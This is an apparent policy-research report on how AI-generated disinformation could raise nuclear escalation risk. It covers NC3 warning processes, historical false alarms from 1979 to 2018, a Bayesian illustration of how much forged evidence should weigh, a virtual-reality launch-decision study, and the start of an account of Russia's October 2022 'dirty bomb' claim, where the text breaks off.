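# Factors that raise escalation risk in nuclear crises under AI-enabled information attack

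## How false information can make a nuclear crisis worse

An AI-enabled information attack uses artificial intelligence to forge, alter, tailor or mass-produce information to mislead an adversary's leaders, analysts or public. In a crisis between nuclear-armed states, such an attack could move a government closer to using nuclear weapons by convincing it that missiles are on their way or that it is losing control of its own forces. The danger of a forgery depends partly on how convincing it is and partly on the circumstances, such as whether leaders have days or only minutes to check it.

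Much of the forged material is synthetic media, meaning images, audio, video or text that AI has made or altered. A deepfake is synthetic media that imitates a real person or event. Leaders are the most direct target. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, the retired US Air Force general Jack Shanahan (2025) gives the example of fake audio or video in which a senior politician or commander seems to make a statement about the crisis. An attacker can also target the analysts who sift incoming reports, by planting a false sign of war preparations or by sending so many plausible leads that they miss the real ones. Communication links carry sensor data to leaders and orders to the forces, and Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, warn that AI could disrupt both.

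The public is the easiest target to reach. The Soufan Center's *War on Minds* (2026) lists the usual means as bulk synthetic content, automated accounts that spread it, and manipulation of the algorithms that choose what people see. In March 2026, during its war with the United States, Iran circulated AI-generated images of the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln. The US military replied on X that the missiles had not come close to the ship, according to GovCon Wire's *Iran & US Adversaries Using AI-Generated Misinformation to Distort Conflicts*. Leaders and their staffs read the same feeds, so a forgery meant for the public can reach them too.

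### From sensor to launch order

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures, sensors and links a state uses to detect an attack and to order or withhold nuclear use. The American system has more than 250 components and must satisfy a rule that Cortino and Murphy describe as "always/never". The forces must always be able to carry out a president's order, and no weapon may ever go off by accident or without that order. False information can threaten either half of the rule, by prompting an order that should not be given or by delaying a genuine one.

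Early warning is the detection and assessment of a possible missile attack. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket engine within minutes of liftoff, and ground radars then track the missile through the middle of its flight. Peter Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”*, describes the next steps using a 2011 document from US Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for American nuclear forces. Staff and machines must first distinguish a real event from background noise such as the aurora or solar glare. They then judge whether it threatens the United States or its allies, and pass the result to command centres. NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command, validates and assesses an apparent attack on North America.

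If the warning is not dismissed at this stage, the president confers with senior advisers. John R. Harvey, writing for the Nautilus Institute, says a decision to fire then goes out as an authenticated "emergency action message", which missile, bomber and submarine crews act on.

Faking a missile attack in the sensor data would be hard, because the American system checks whether infrared satellites and radars, which measure different physical things, agree. Intelligence is more vulnerable to false information. The Pentagon's description of how it monitors a situation includes field commanders' assessments, classified intelligence and open sources alongside sensor data. Under Strategic Command's 2011 instruction, notice that hostilities may be imminent is expected to come from intelligence, not satellites. A doctored satellite picture or a fake recording can therefore enter the assessment process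 before any missile is launched, and can affect how people interpret an ambiguous signal an hour later.

False information can also reach NC3 from connected systems. Herbert Lin (2025), in *AI and Nuclear Weapons*, a set of slides for the Pugwash disarmament conferences, points out that NC3 has never been fully isolated: it shares equipment with conventional forces, uses commercial satellites and serves leaders whose other information feeds may be corrupt. Shanahan adds that those leaders may not know that AI played any part in producing the information they see.

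Some of the checks on this route loosen in a crisis. The 2011 instruction describes a separate warning service for regional commanders, who face missiles with short flight times and accept more false reports in exchange for speed. In peacetime, its operators must take two actions to release a missile report, which guards against slips. In a crisis, the site commander may cut that to one. Strategic Command may have replaced the instruction since, but its warning that the potential for false reports "can never be eliminated" probably still holds. The regional service also shares satellites with the national one, and Hayes notes that a fault in shared equipment can affect both.

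### Four escalation pathways

A conflict escalates when it grows in intensity or scope and crosses a line that at least one side considers significant. An escalation pathway is a sequence of events and decisions that moves a crisis towards the use of nuclear weapons. Writers on the subject usually sort these pathways by what the people involved intended.

In deliberate escalation, a state intentionally crosses a threshold in the conflict. For example, leaders who believe that a nuclear attack is imminent may decide to strike the opponent's nuclear forces first.

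Escalation is inadvertent when a state takes a step that it considers tolerable but its rival considers far more serious. For example, one side might use AI in a cyberattack on a satellite to hamper the enemy's conventional forces. If the satellite also supports nuclear forces, the enemy may respond as though its nuclear deterrent were under attack.

Accidental escalation comes from a mistake or an unauthorised act. For example, a faulty warning system might report missiles that do not exist, leading the state to fire in response.

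In catalytic escalation, a third party provokes two others into fighting. *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* (James Johnson, Modern War Institute at West Point, 2021) describes a hypothetical state that hires hackers to make a deepfake of a second country's commanders planning a surprise attack on a third. The hackers leak the video into the third country's AI-assisted intelligence systems. The third country strikes first, and the second, which had planned no attack, retaliates.

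Deception makes these categories hard to keep apart. A president who orders a launch on forged evidence acts deliberately but because of a mistake, which an outsider may have instigated. Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, makes the same point about early-warning false alarms, where the order is intentional but the belief behind it is false. For preventing such an order, where the false belief came from and why nobody corrected it in time matter more than which category fits.

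### Triggers and aggravating factors

In 2016 a website called AWD News published a false report that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack if it interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry said the report was fictitious, and the dispute did not escalate further.

The AWD News report was a trigger, an event that starts a crisis or provokes a response. It provoked a nuclear threat from a serving minister without the help of AI. Aggravating factors make escalation more likely once a crisis or deception has begun. The Modern War Institute article lists four that could make manipulated information catastrophic: compromised communications, nuclear forces on high alert, compressed decision time, and launch authority given in advance to subordinates such as submarine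 commanders. When the AWD News report appeared, however, Israel and Pakistan were not in a military confrontation, and a public denial came with plenty of time to work.

Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) give a fuller list of factors in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (June 2025). The paper covers AI that armed forces use outside their nuclear systems, so it only partly addresses enemy deception. It separates contextual factors, which are features of the states and the conflict, from socio-technical factors, which arise when people work with AI. The table lists the contextual factors.

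| Contextual factor | Where the risk is higher | Where it is lower, or the effect is mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrine | Russia and the United States keep the option of using nuclear weapons first | China declares that it will not use them first |
| Alert status | Russia and the United States can launch within minutes | China and India usually store warheads apart from launchers; France has no policy of launching on warning |
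| Launch authority | One leader decides alone | Several people must approve |
| Alliances | A nuclear state's promise to defend others adds parties and complexity | |
| Scale of the conflict | Many actors and theatres leave more room for misreading | |
| Distance | Neighbours such as India and Pakistan have short missile flight times | Fear of fallout on its own territory may restrain a neighbour |
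| Size and variety of arsenal | Small forces, as in India, North Korea and Pakistan, are easier to destroy in a first strike | Large, varied forces are likely to survive one |

"Launching on warning" means firing after sensors indicate an attack but before any warhead has landed. This makes false information especially dangerous because the state acts before there can be an explosion, the best possible evidence of an attack.

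The socio-technical factors mostly concern decision-support systems, software that organises data for commanders, predicts events or recommends actions. These systems can be opaque, so users cannot see why one has flagged a threat. They can also be brittle, failing when conditions differ from those they were built for. Users also show automation bias, a tendency to accept a machine's output without much scrutiny, and even someone who understands the software may not have time to check it. SIPRI considers predictions about intentions particularly unreliable. Software can use physical laws to calculate where a missile will land, but whether a troop movement is a bluff depends on what someone is thinking.

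An adversary can also manipulate the data that a machine-learning system receives, causing it to misjudge a threat. A forged video becomes more credible when a hurried user sees only an opaque system's assessment and not the doubtful video behind it. Conventional and nuclear forces are also often entangled: they share satellites, missiles or command posts, so a hostile act against one can look like an act against the other.

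### How much does AI add?

Lin, a research fellow at Stanford University, argued in the March 2026 *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article "AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation" that AI's effect on the information environment adds a serious danger of nuclear escalation. He counts outright lies, provocative posts, true but misleading facts and distractions as corruption of that environment. Large language models, the AI systems that generate text and increasingly images and video, let people with little expertise produce all of this in enormous volume, which widens the range of possible attackers.

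Part of the problem Lin describes is analysts' workload. In a passage that the Genetic Literacy Project reprinted in April 2026, he argues that plausible false leads flood the system and that analysts have to treat each one as potentially meaningful. If a team can check ten reports an hour and a hundred arrive, most must wait or go up the chain unchecked while the crisis continues. This leaves less time to think, even though missile flight times are unchanged. Under that pressure, people rely on quick judgements and on what they already expect, and an attacker can tailor material to fit those expectations.

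Lin applies the argument to three hypothetical crises: one over Taiwan, one between the United States and North Korea, and one in Europe triggered by a NATO exercise. In *Disinformation as a multiplier of existential threat*, the introduction to the same issue of the magazine, Drollette (2026) says that these scenarios show AI shaping perceptions, contaminating intelligence and destabilising the signals nuclear states use to convey their intentions. Hypothetical scenarios can establish that a chain of events is coherent, but not how often it would occur.

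In *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, an essay for AI Frontiers, Peter W. Singer (2026) argues that attention to AI and nuclear weapons has been misdirected. He thinks nuclear use will always depend on decisions about politics and war. In his view, no elected leader would let a machine make the most important decision of a lifetime, and authoritarian rulers are even less willing to share power. He cites China, where he says the chairman of the Central Military Commission alone can order a launch, though SIPRI thinks a collective body may have to approve it. His main evidence is the 2026 war between Iran and the United States. All parties used AI, and American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks, but he sees no link between the decision to go to war and the dangers AI researchers had warned about.

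That evidence is weaker than it looks for this question, because Iran has no nuclear weapons and so the war never made two nuclear-armed governments fear each other's first strike. Singer also disagrees with Lin less than his title suggests. He accepts that AI makes humans more likely to start a nuclear war, through arms racing, misperception and weapons that shorten decision time, and he writes that deepfakes have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers. But he rejects the idea that AI itself will make the decision. Shanahan, who worries a lot about corrupted intelligence, likewise found no evidence in 2025 that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems.

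The sceptics have a better argument about why forgeries work. Johnson's Modern War Institute article cites research suggesting that people accept a fake because it fits what they already believe, not because they are gullible. If so, a forged attack plan will persuade only a government that already expects an attack, and the political conflict accounts for much of the forgery's effect. Earlier evidence also favours the sceptics. Brookings' *Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran* notes that AI material made up only a small fraction of the misleading content early in the Israel–Hamas war and did not derail the 2024 elections. But the article also reports that observers described an unprecedented volume of AI material in the Iran war, so the earlier record may be a poor guide to the next crisis.

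Deciding between the two views requires knowing whether the same leaders, in the same dispute, would have escalated without the AI-made material. A dated record from a real crisis could help. If a forgery reached a government before it raised its alert level, and the government stood down once it learned the truth, that would support Lin. If officials had already given the order and only used the forgery to justify it, that would support Singer. Experiments can give comparable groups the same crisis with and without false reports, and with more or less time to decide. If the false reports had an effect only when time was short, that would suggest that forgeries and deadlines are dangerous chiefly in combination. Lin's claim about overload is the easiest to test, since an exercise can measure how many false leads analysts clear before a decision is due, and whether AI tools for detecting fakes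 let them keep up. Evidence from real crises will come more slowly, because governments classify most of the relevant records and no confrontation between two nuclear-armed states has yet ended in nuclear use, so researchers can observe only the steps that come before it.

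## False missile warnings and the minutes left to decide

Most of what researchers know about how governments react to false signs of nuclear attack comes from accidents. Warning systems have several times shown missiles that did not exist, and staff had to work out the truth before a deadline. Nobody was trying to deceive them, so these cases may understate what a deliberate forgery could do. The cases show which evidence exposed the error and how many minutes that took. Those minutes reduce decision time, the interval between when a leader hears of a possible attack and the last moment an order can take effect before impact.

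### 1979: exercise data on the live screens

On 9 November 1979, the displays at NORAD's headquarters in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, showed a mass Soviet missile attack. The data came from a test scenario that had entered the live warning system, which automatically sent it to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified records, calls that a distortion because software for testing NORAD's computers had somehow fed the live display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

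The best account of the next few minutes is a top-secret memo from Harold Brown, the defence secretary, to President Jimmy Carter. William Odom forwarded it to his superior, the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Brown wrote that NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false, and that they rightly began the procedures for a mass raid. Within sixty seconds, officers at the Pentagon's command centre and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, had noticed discrepancies. The infrared satellites were working normally but showed no launches to match the display, and radars had detected none of the more than 200 submarine-launched missiles it showed. A conference of senior officers declared the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm. A later posting by the National Security Archive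 gives 1,400 missiles on the screens and eight minutes before NORAD reached its conclusion.

The officers could check the display because sensor data reached them by two routes. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a Senate investigation of the alarms that followed in 1980, explains that the satellites and coastal radars sent their data straight to four command posts. NORAD, one of the four, also sent the other three its own processed version. The exercise data contaminated only the processed version.

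NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president. Accounts differ on whether the response went further. Wright (2015) writes in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes, while Daryl Kimball (2019) of the Arms Control Association says both forces went on full alert. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and that nobody ordered a higher alert for any nuclear force. Brown had a motive to reassure Carter, but he was writing in secret, within two weeks of the alarm, to the one person entitled to see every record, so his account is probably right.

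The good outcome also depended on timing. Wright points out that tension with Moscow was low, so officers were sceptical from the start, and that the radar sites happened to have nothing else to report. Unrelated launches on the radars would have made the warning much harder to dismiss. Such launches were not rare. In March 1980 Soviet forces fired missiles from the Kuril Islands during training, and the possible track of one covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) records that the emergency conference that followed settled the matter in five minutes. If those missiles had been launched during the November alarm, the radar data would have seemed to confirm the false warning.

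Brown also assured Carter that the fault could not recur, because staff could no longer connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. Four months later, during testing of a new radar site, the system registered a simulated target as real and NORAD had to convene another conference, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events* (1980). The site was not yet in service, and the staff caught the error.

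Robert Gates, later the defence secretary, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then rang again to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when Odom rang a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the call to 9 November 1979, but Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. The June date fits better because early that morning a faulty chip in a NORAD communications device was replacing zeros with 2s in the field that gave the number of missiles, which would produce figures like 2,200.

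The June fault was easy to recognise. Strategic Air Command's screens showed two missiles, then more eighteen seconds later, and then none, while the Pentagon received something different. Bomber crews started their engines as a precaution, but Hart and Goldwater found that every command post concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors showed nothing, the sequence made no sense as an attack, and the posts disagreed with one another. The November display was more convincing because people had written the scenario to look like a real attack, and every post received it, so the posts did not disagree. This made it more like a forgery than a malfunction would be, and only the separate sensor lines showed that it was false.

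### 1983: five missiles and a blank radar

In the Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983, the duty officer had much less to check the warning against. Shortly after midnight, a fairly new satellite warning system reported that a missile had left a base in the United States, then reported four more. The officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, was in a bunker south of Moscow and had to tell his superiors whether the launches were real.

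Soviet ground radars showed no missiles, but that early this was weak evidence, because a missile from the American interior takes many minutes to climb above a distant radar's horizon. After about five minutes, Petrov decided to report a malfunction. He explained years later that he had expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles and that he distrusted the new system. He also said that he had never been certain. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the heat of rocket engines.

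Relations were among the worst of the Cold War. A Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner earlier that month, killing 269 people. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) reports that a secret 1990 American review found the United States may have "inadvertently placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger" in 1983. Petrov's superiors might therefore have believed a confirmed report. They never had to judge one, because Petrov, whose job was to assess the warning, rejected it. He had no authority to launch anything himself, and a decision to retaliate would have had to go through the general staff and the political leadership.

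Petrov judged the 1983 warning false mainly because it showed too few missiles for a real first strike. If it had shown hundreds, as NORAD's false alarm did in 1979, then for several minutes his distrust of the equipment would have been almost his only reason to doubt it.

### 1995 and 2018

In January 1995, a false alarm reached a head of state. Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from the coast of Norway to study the northern lights, and on Russian radars it resembled the start of an American nuclear attack. Norway had given notice, but the message had not reached the radar crews. According to Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019), President Boris Yeltsin said he had activated his mobile nuclear command system. Within minutes, the radars showed the rocket heading away from Russia. The false alarm came from misinterpreting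 the radar data, since the sensors had worked correctly.

On 13 January 2018 Hawaii's emergency agency sent an alert to phones across the state warning of an incoming ballistic missile and saying it was not a drill. An employee had sent it by mistake during an exercise. American sensors showed no launch, and nuclear commanders had no attack to answer, but the agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to those phones. An intercontinental missile would have landed before then. Emails highlighted by the National Security Archive describe "confusion at U.S. military facilities". One officer at Pacific Command noted that most of his yoga class ran out when a woman shouted about a missile, while most people in town carried on getting their coffee.

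### How often warning staff face a false alarm

A workshop in October 2018 examined how social media might mislead nuclear early warning. Its report, Technology for Global Security's *Social Media Storms and Nuclear Early Warning Systems* (2019), gives a figure of 1,152 "moderately serious" false alarms in the American system from 1977 to 1984, almost three a week. No current figure is public. According to the report, the rate has probably risen, because wars now involve missiles almost daily and debris regularly falls from orbit.

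The number is less alarming than it sounds because it counts missile display conferences, the lowest of three levels at which command posts confer about a possible threat. Hart and Goldwater report that in 1979 and the first half of 1980, staff held 147 such conferences on possible threats to North America and another 3,703 on routine matters. Four cases went up to a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior officers. None reached the third level, the missile attack conference, which brings in the president.

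Marsh (1985), in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a US Naval Postgraduate School thesis, objects to counting every display conference as a false alarm, and counts six false alarms at NORAD from 1978 through 1980. She attributes the rise in conferences partly to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests, and a change in the Joint Chiefs' rules for calling one. The figure of 1,152 conferences is therefore best read as a measure of workload, since only a handful came anywhere near a decision on nuclear forces.

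Workload still affects decision time. If two alarms arrive together from independent systems, staff may have to resolve one before the other, which could take longer than the time available, according to the workshop's report. The cross-check between satellites and radars would then finish too late, even if both were working. Single alarms in these years took about five to seven minutes to resolve. Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, logged a threat conference that began at 4:42 p.m. and ended at 4:49, when NORAD traced the warning to a computer mistake at a radar site. That site was among the last in the warning sequence, so earlier sensors would probably have detected a real attack first.

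### A missile attack minute by minute

An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, while one launched from a submarine near the coast may take 10 to 15. The workshop estimated that detection, cross-checking, assessment, briefing the president and making a decision take at least 13 minutes in total, and more probably 15. Ordering and carrying out a launch takes another four to eight minutes, so the last useful moment for an order is four to eight minutes before impact. The table combines these figures with Hart and Goldwater's sequence of sensors.

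| Minutes after launch | Long flight, about 30 minutes | Short flight, 10 to 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Missiles leave silos on another continent | Missiles leave a submarine offshore |
| First few | Satellites detect the rocket engines | Satellites detect the engines, then coastal radars track the missiles |
| 2 to 11 | Staff assess the satellite reports and wait for the northern radars | Last moment for an order that gets missiles away before impact |
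| 10 to 15 | Northern radars can confirm or contradict the satellites | First explosions |
| 13 to 15 | Earliest point by which the president has heard the briefing and decided | Too late for launch before impact |
| 17 to 23 | Missiles leave American silos, if the president ordered it at the earliest point | |
| 22 to 26 | Last moment for an order that gets missiles away before impact | |
| 30 | First explosions | |

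If a missile has a long flight, the president could wait 7 to 13 minutes past the earliest decision point. The six minutes of checking in November 1979 would fit within that time, but a second round of checks might not. If the flight is short, the president could not wait at all, because the last useful moment for an order passes before the process can produce a decision. Some steps could run faster than the workshop assumed, but they would have to be much shorter for a decision to come in time.

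Published estimates of how long the president would have to decide vary. Gates wrote that Brzezinski reckoned on three to seven minutes to order retaliation, and more recent accounts often give 15. These estimates count from different starting points and assume different attacks, so they conflict less than they seem to. The shorter ones match how little time officials felt they had. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon's command centre rang Odom to report a submarine-launched missile off Oregon. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes him as telling Brzezinski that it made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes". The radar had picked up an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit. Missile flight times between India and Pakistan are even shorter.

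The deadline is strict only for forces that an attack can destroy, chiefly missiles in fixed silos. Submarines at sea can retaliate hours later. Wright calculated in 2015 that losing every silo would still leave the United States about 1,050 warheads at sea, and concluded that launching on warning adds almost nothing to deterrence. Defenders of the option reply that Russia must believe American silo missiles could launch before they are hit, and that presidents should keep every choice open. Wright's argument is stronger on the numbers. But even with submarines at sea, a president would be under pressure if advisers said at minute 15 that hundreds of missiles would be gone at minute 30. The workshop's report describes the president's choice as one between losing most of the force and making "an enormous error".

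The risk that a false alarm leads to nuclear war also depends on launch policy. Marsh modelled the American warning system and found that accidental nuclear war was unlikely under a policy of launch under attack, but significantly more likely under launch on warning. Other writers use the two terms interchangeably.

### Could a social media post tip the balance?

The Nautilus Institute, Technology for Global Security and a Stanford University project on preventive defence organised the workshop with recent cases in mind. Social media had played a part in six nuclear-related episodes in the Asia-Pacific between August 2017 and January 2018. In one, a fake message in September 2017 announced an evacuation of American civilians from South Korea, which would normally be a sign of coming war. US Forces Korea quickly denied it.

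Participants considered three kinds of post: statements by heads of state and other prominent people, reports from the field of missiles moving or launching, and public false alarms that suggest a warning system is already oversensitive. Any of these might move warning staff from "no attack underway" to "possible attack". The report states that Twitter feeds ran on monitors in US Strategic Command's operations room, beside imagery of missile trajectories, although outsiders don't know how much weight staff gave them.

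To keep the discussion manageable, the workshop assumed that social media has an influence only "at the margin", meaning that it adds to intelligence and sensor data and no commander would order a launch because of posts alone. The report calls this a working hypothesis "that may not be sound". The assumption is reasonable for the United States, which can check a post against satellite and radar data, but much weaker for North Korea, which has no long-range sensors. The report suggests that Pyongyang's first warning of approaching missiles or bombers might come from Twitter or Facebook, in which case a post would be most of the evidence.

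Even where the assumption holds, a marginal influence can have a large effect. A follow-up meeting of fifty specialists in January 2019 listed counterfeit reports of strikes and the spoofing of decision-support systems among the new dangers, according to *Synthesis Report–NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability* (Hayes, Kampmark and colleagues, 2019). A counterfeit report matters most when a sensor has already raised the alarm.

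### An illustrative calculation

Bayes' rule describes how far a piece of evidence should change a belief. In its simplest form:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence during an attack, divided by the probability of seeing it when there is none. A ratio of 1 means the evidence is worthless, and a large ratio means it strongly favours an attack. The numbers below are invented for illustration and are not estimates for any real warning system.

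Suppose that in a quiet period the odds of an attack at a given moment are 1 to 100,000, and that a serious sensor alarm is 1,000 times more likely during an attack than otherwise. The alarm raises the odds to 1 to 100, a probability of about 1%, so even an alarm this good is almost certainly false. Then a second report seems to confirm the attack, perhaps a video of missiles rising from their silos. Staff believe such a video is 50 times more likely during a real attack, which raises the odds to 50 to 100, or about 33%. In a crisis, with starting odds of 1 to 1,000, the same alarm raises the probability to 50% and the same video raises it to 98%.

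| Evidence | Quiet period | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| Video alone, ratio 50 | 0.05% | 5% |
| Sensor alarm alone | 1% | 50% |
| Alarm and video, ratio 50 | 33% | 98% |
| Alarm and video, ratio 2.5 | 2.4% | 71% |

The second row supports the workshop's assumption. By itself, the video leaves an attack very unlikely, even in a crisis. Added to an alarm, it moves a president from probable disbelief to a one-in-three chance of attack, or from even odds to near certainty. The video's marginal effect can be large because, although its likelihood ratio is the same in every case, the change in probability depends on how likely an attack already seemed.

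The mistake is using a ratio of 50, which might come from assuming that half of all real attacks would produce such a video, while only 1% of false alarms would do so by coincidence. That reasoning is sound if nobody is making fakes. But if someone wants to start a war or worsen an existing panic, and a convincing fake therefore accompanies 20% of false alarms, the ratio falls to 50 divided by 20, or 2.5, and the last row of the table applies. The video then barely changes the probability of a real attack in the quiet period, and in the crisis most of the 71% comes from the starting odds and the alarm.

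If fake evidence of an attack accompanies a fraction f of false alarms, that kind of evidence can have a likelihood ratio of at most 1/f, even if it appears in every real attack. When f is 20%, the limit is 5. A ratio of 50 would require fakes in at most 2% of false alarms, and cheap video generators make that hard to believe for anything that circulates online. The weight a video deserves therefore depends much more on how easily someone could have made it without an attack than on its quality.

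Multiplying ratios also requires the pieces of evidence to be independent. Thousands of people in Hawaii could have posted that a missile was coming, all repeating one mistaken message. Counting each post separately would have produced near certainty from that single mistake. A warning centre would make the same error, less obviously, if a report of a sensor alarm leaked and the centre counted the resulting news story as separate evidence.

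Evidence against an attack changes the odds in the same way and can be very strong. Suppose the probability of an attack is 98%, as in the crisis case, but the radars that should by now be tracking the missiles show nothing. If radars would miss a real mass attack only one time in a thousand, the odds fall from 50 to 1 in favor of an attack to 20 to 1 against, a probability of about 5%. This is roughly how officers ruled out an attack in 1979. Petrov's radars could not help him during his first minutes because they would have shown nothing even if the attack was real. A long decision time allows radar evidence to arrive, whereas a forged video can arrive in the first minute.

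The illustration starts from a 1% chance of a real attack, which is far too high for an ordinary display conference. At that rate, the 1,152 conferences should have included about eleven real attacks, and there were none. The ratio of 1,000 therefore suits only a rare and serious alarm, such as that of November 1979. Different starting odds would change every figure in the table, but not the ceiling on evidence that can be faked. In response, the workshop looked for evidence with a higher ceiling, and one of its groups proposed an international body that would pass sensor data impartially to all sides in a crisis.

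### A president's fifteen minutes in virtual reality

Presidents are unlikely to do this arithmetic under pressure. Few simulations test how people decide in those minutes, but Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt, of the University of Hamburg's peace research institute, built one in virtual reality. They called it The Nuclear Biscuit, after the card that carries a president's authentication codes.

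Participants in the simulation wear a headset and play the president. In a profile of Weiner, Annelise Riles describes how they are sworn in and then learn of an incoming strike. *15 Minutes to Save the World*, from Kütt's institute, IFSH, explains that early warning systems report nuclear missiles heading for the United States, and the player has 15 minutes to choose among retaliatory strikes that would kill between 5 and 45 million people. Advisers and information arrive throughout. The simulation stops as a military aide displays the codes needed to order a launch, without showing what happens next.

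Weiner and Kütt ran one experiment and two controlled observations from September to December 2021, with students at Princeton University and policy professionals in Washington, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security. They recorded what players did and interviewed them afterwards. While the work was still under way, Kütt said in a Guardian report, reproduced in ISPR's *'15 minutes to save the world'*, that the great majority had picked one of the three options offered and "only very few decided not to respond". Weiner added that people felt they were deciding under uncertainty. In a later seminar summary, the two wrote that their results call into question whether any president would meet the basic expectations of rational choice when facing an incoming strike.

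Kütt's "great majority" is vague for such a striking claim. He gave no count or percentage and did not separate the students from the professionals. Weiner and Kütt (2025) deposited the transcripts of play and interviews for *Nuclear Biscuit* in a public archive, with release set for December 2025, so other researchers can now count for themselves. The players were not presidents and knew nobody would die, which might have made them readier to launch than a real leader, or calmer because they were less frightened.

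According to public descriptions of the study, every player had the same 15 minutes, so the results cannot show that a longer deadline would have produced fewer launches. The descriptions also report no comparison between players who saw forged confirmation and players who did not. The study supports a narrower conclusion, that most people choose a strike when a warning comes with a short deadline and a list of strikes.

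The list of options may be part of the reason. In a later survey experiment, Weiner gave some people an explicit option not to launch, and more of them declined to launch than in a group that saw only strike options. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* quotes Weiner as explaining that some people who would otherwise have picked the strike with the lowest casualties switched to no launch once it was listed, which suggests that under stress they had not thought to ask for it. Daniel Post, a former nuclear strike adviser at US Strategic Command, and his colleagues found a similar effect in surveys about a war with Iran. Adding a second, deadlier option made the smaller strike look acceptable, and people who had refused to strike changed their minds.

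A president who doubts a warning therefore also needs advisers to present waiting as an option. When the missiles' flight time is short, the president can wait only if willing to let the first ones land.

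## Russia's "dirty bomb" accusation of October 2022

In October 2022, Russia falsely claimed that Ukraine was about to set off a "dirty bomb" and blame Moscow for it. A dirty bomb uses conventional explosives to scatter radioactive material, which contaminates an area without causing a nuclear explosion. Western officials feared that Russia was preparing an excuse to use a nuclear weapon. Unlike the missile alarms of 1979 to 1995, which came from faults and misread sensors and gave officers minutes to catch the error, this false information was deliberate, and other governments had days to respond.

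### The army at Kherson

Russia made the accusation while it was losing ground. *Six Days in October*, a chronology by Lachlan MacKenzie of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes a surprise Ukrainian offensive in early September that made rapid gains in the Kharkiv region, and a slower one in the south that threatened to trap about 25,000 Russian troops on the west bank of the Dnipro, around the city of Kherson. On 21 October, Ukraine's southern command said that Russia was moving units and ammunition to the east bank, according to DFRLab's *Russian War Report* (2022). It was unclear whether the remaining troops would cross in an orderly way. Russia had declared the Kherson region its own territory on 30 September, and its officials had been warning that Russia could use nuclear weapons to defend annexed land.

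By October 2022 the accusation was eight months old. *Russian Misinformation About Ukrainian Radiological Weapons Capabilities and Intentions* (Goldenberg and Potter, 2022) traces it to a pro-Kremlin Telegram channel, which on 4 February published screenshots that supposedly showed Ukrainian nationalists preparing a radioactive device. A Ukrainian news agency replied that the screenshots showed an improvised bomb with a radiation meter placed on top, and that the Ukrainian captions were too clumsy to have been written by a native speaker. On 6 March several Russian news agencies ran almost identical stories, all citing the same unnamed official. Russia rarely made the accusation abroad that spring, so Goldenberg and Potter thought it was meant for Russians. In October Russia's most senior officials repeated it to foreign governments.

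### Six days of warnings

On the morning of Sunday 23 October, the state news agency RIA Novosti reported the alleged plot, citing "credible sources in various countries", according to Meduza's *A pretext for escalation* (2022). RIA named a uranium-processing plant in the Dnipropetrovsk region and the Institute for Nuclear Research in Kyiv as the builders. The Bell's *Russian statements raise fears of catastrophic false-flag attacks* adds that RIA accused Ukraine's presidential office of secretly seeking nuclear weapon components from Britain.

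The same day, Russia's defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, called his American, British, French and Turkish counterparts. The Institute for the Study of War (2022), a research group in Washington, noted that the Russian ministry's accounts of the British, French and Turkish calls mention a dirty bomb, but its account of the call with the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, does not. The American, British and French governments replied within hours. They called the allegations "transparently false" and warned Russia not to use them as a pretext, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S., U.K., France Jointly Reject Russia 'Dirty Bomb' Claim* (2022).

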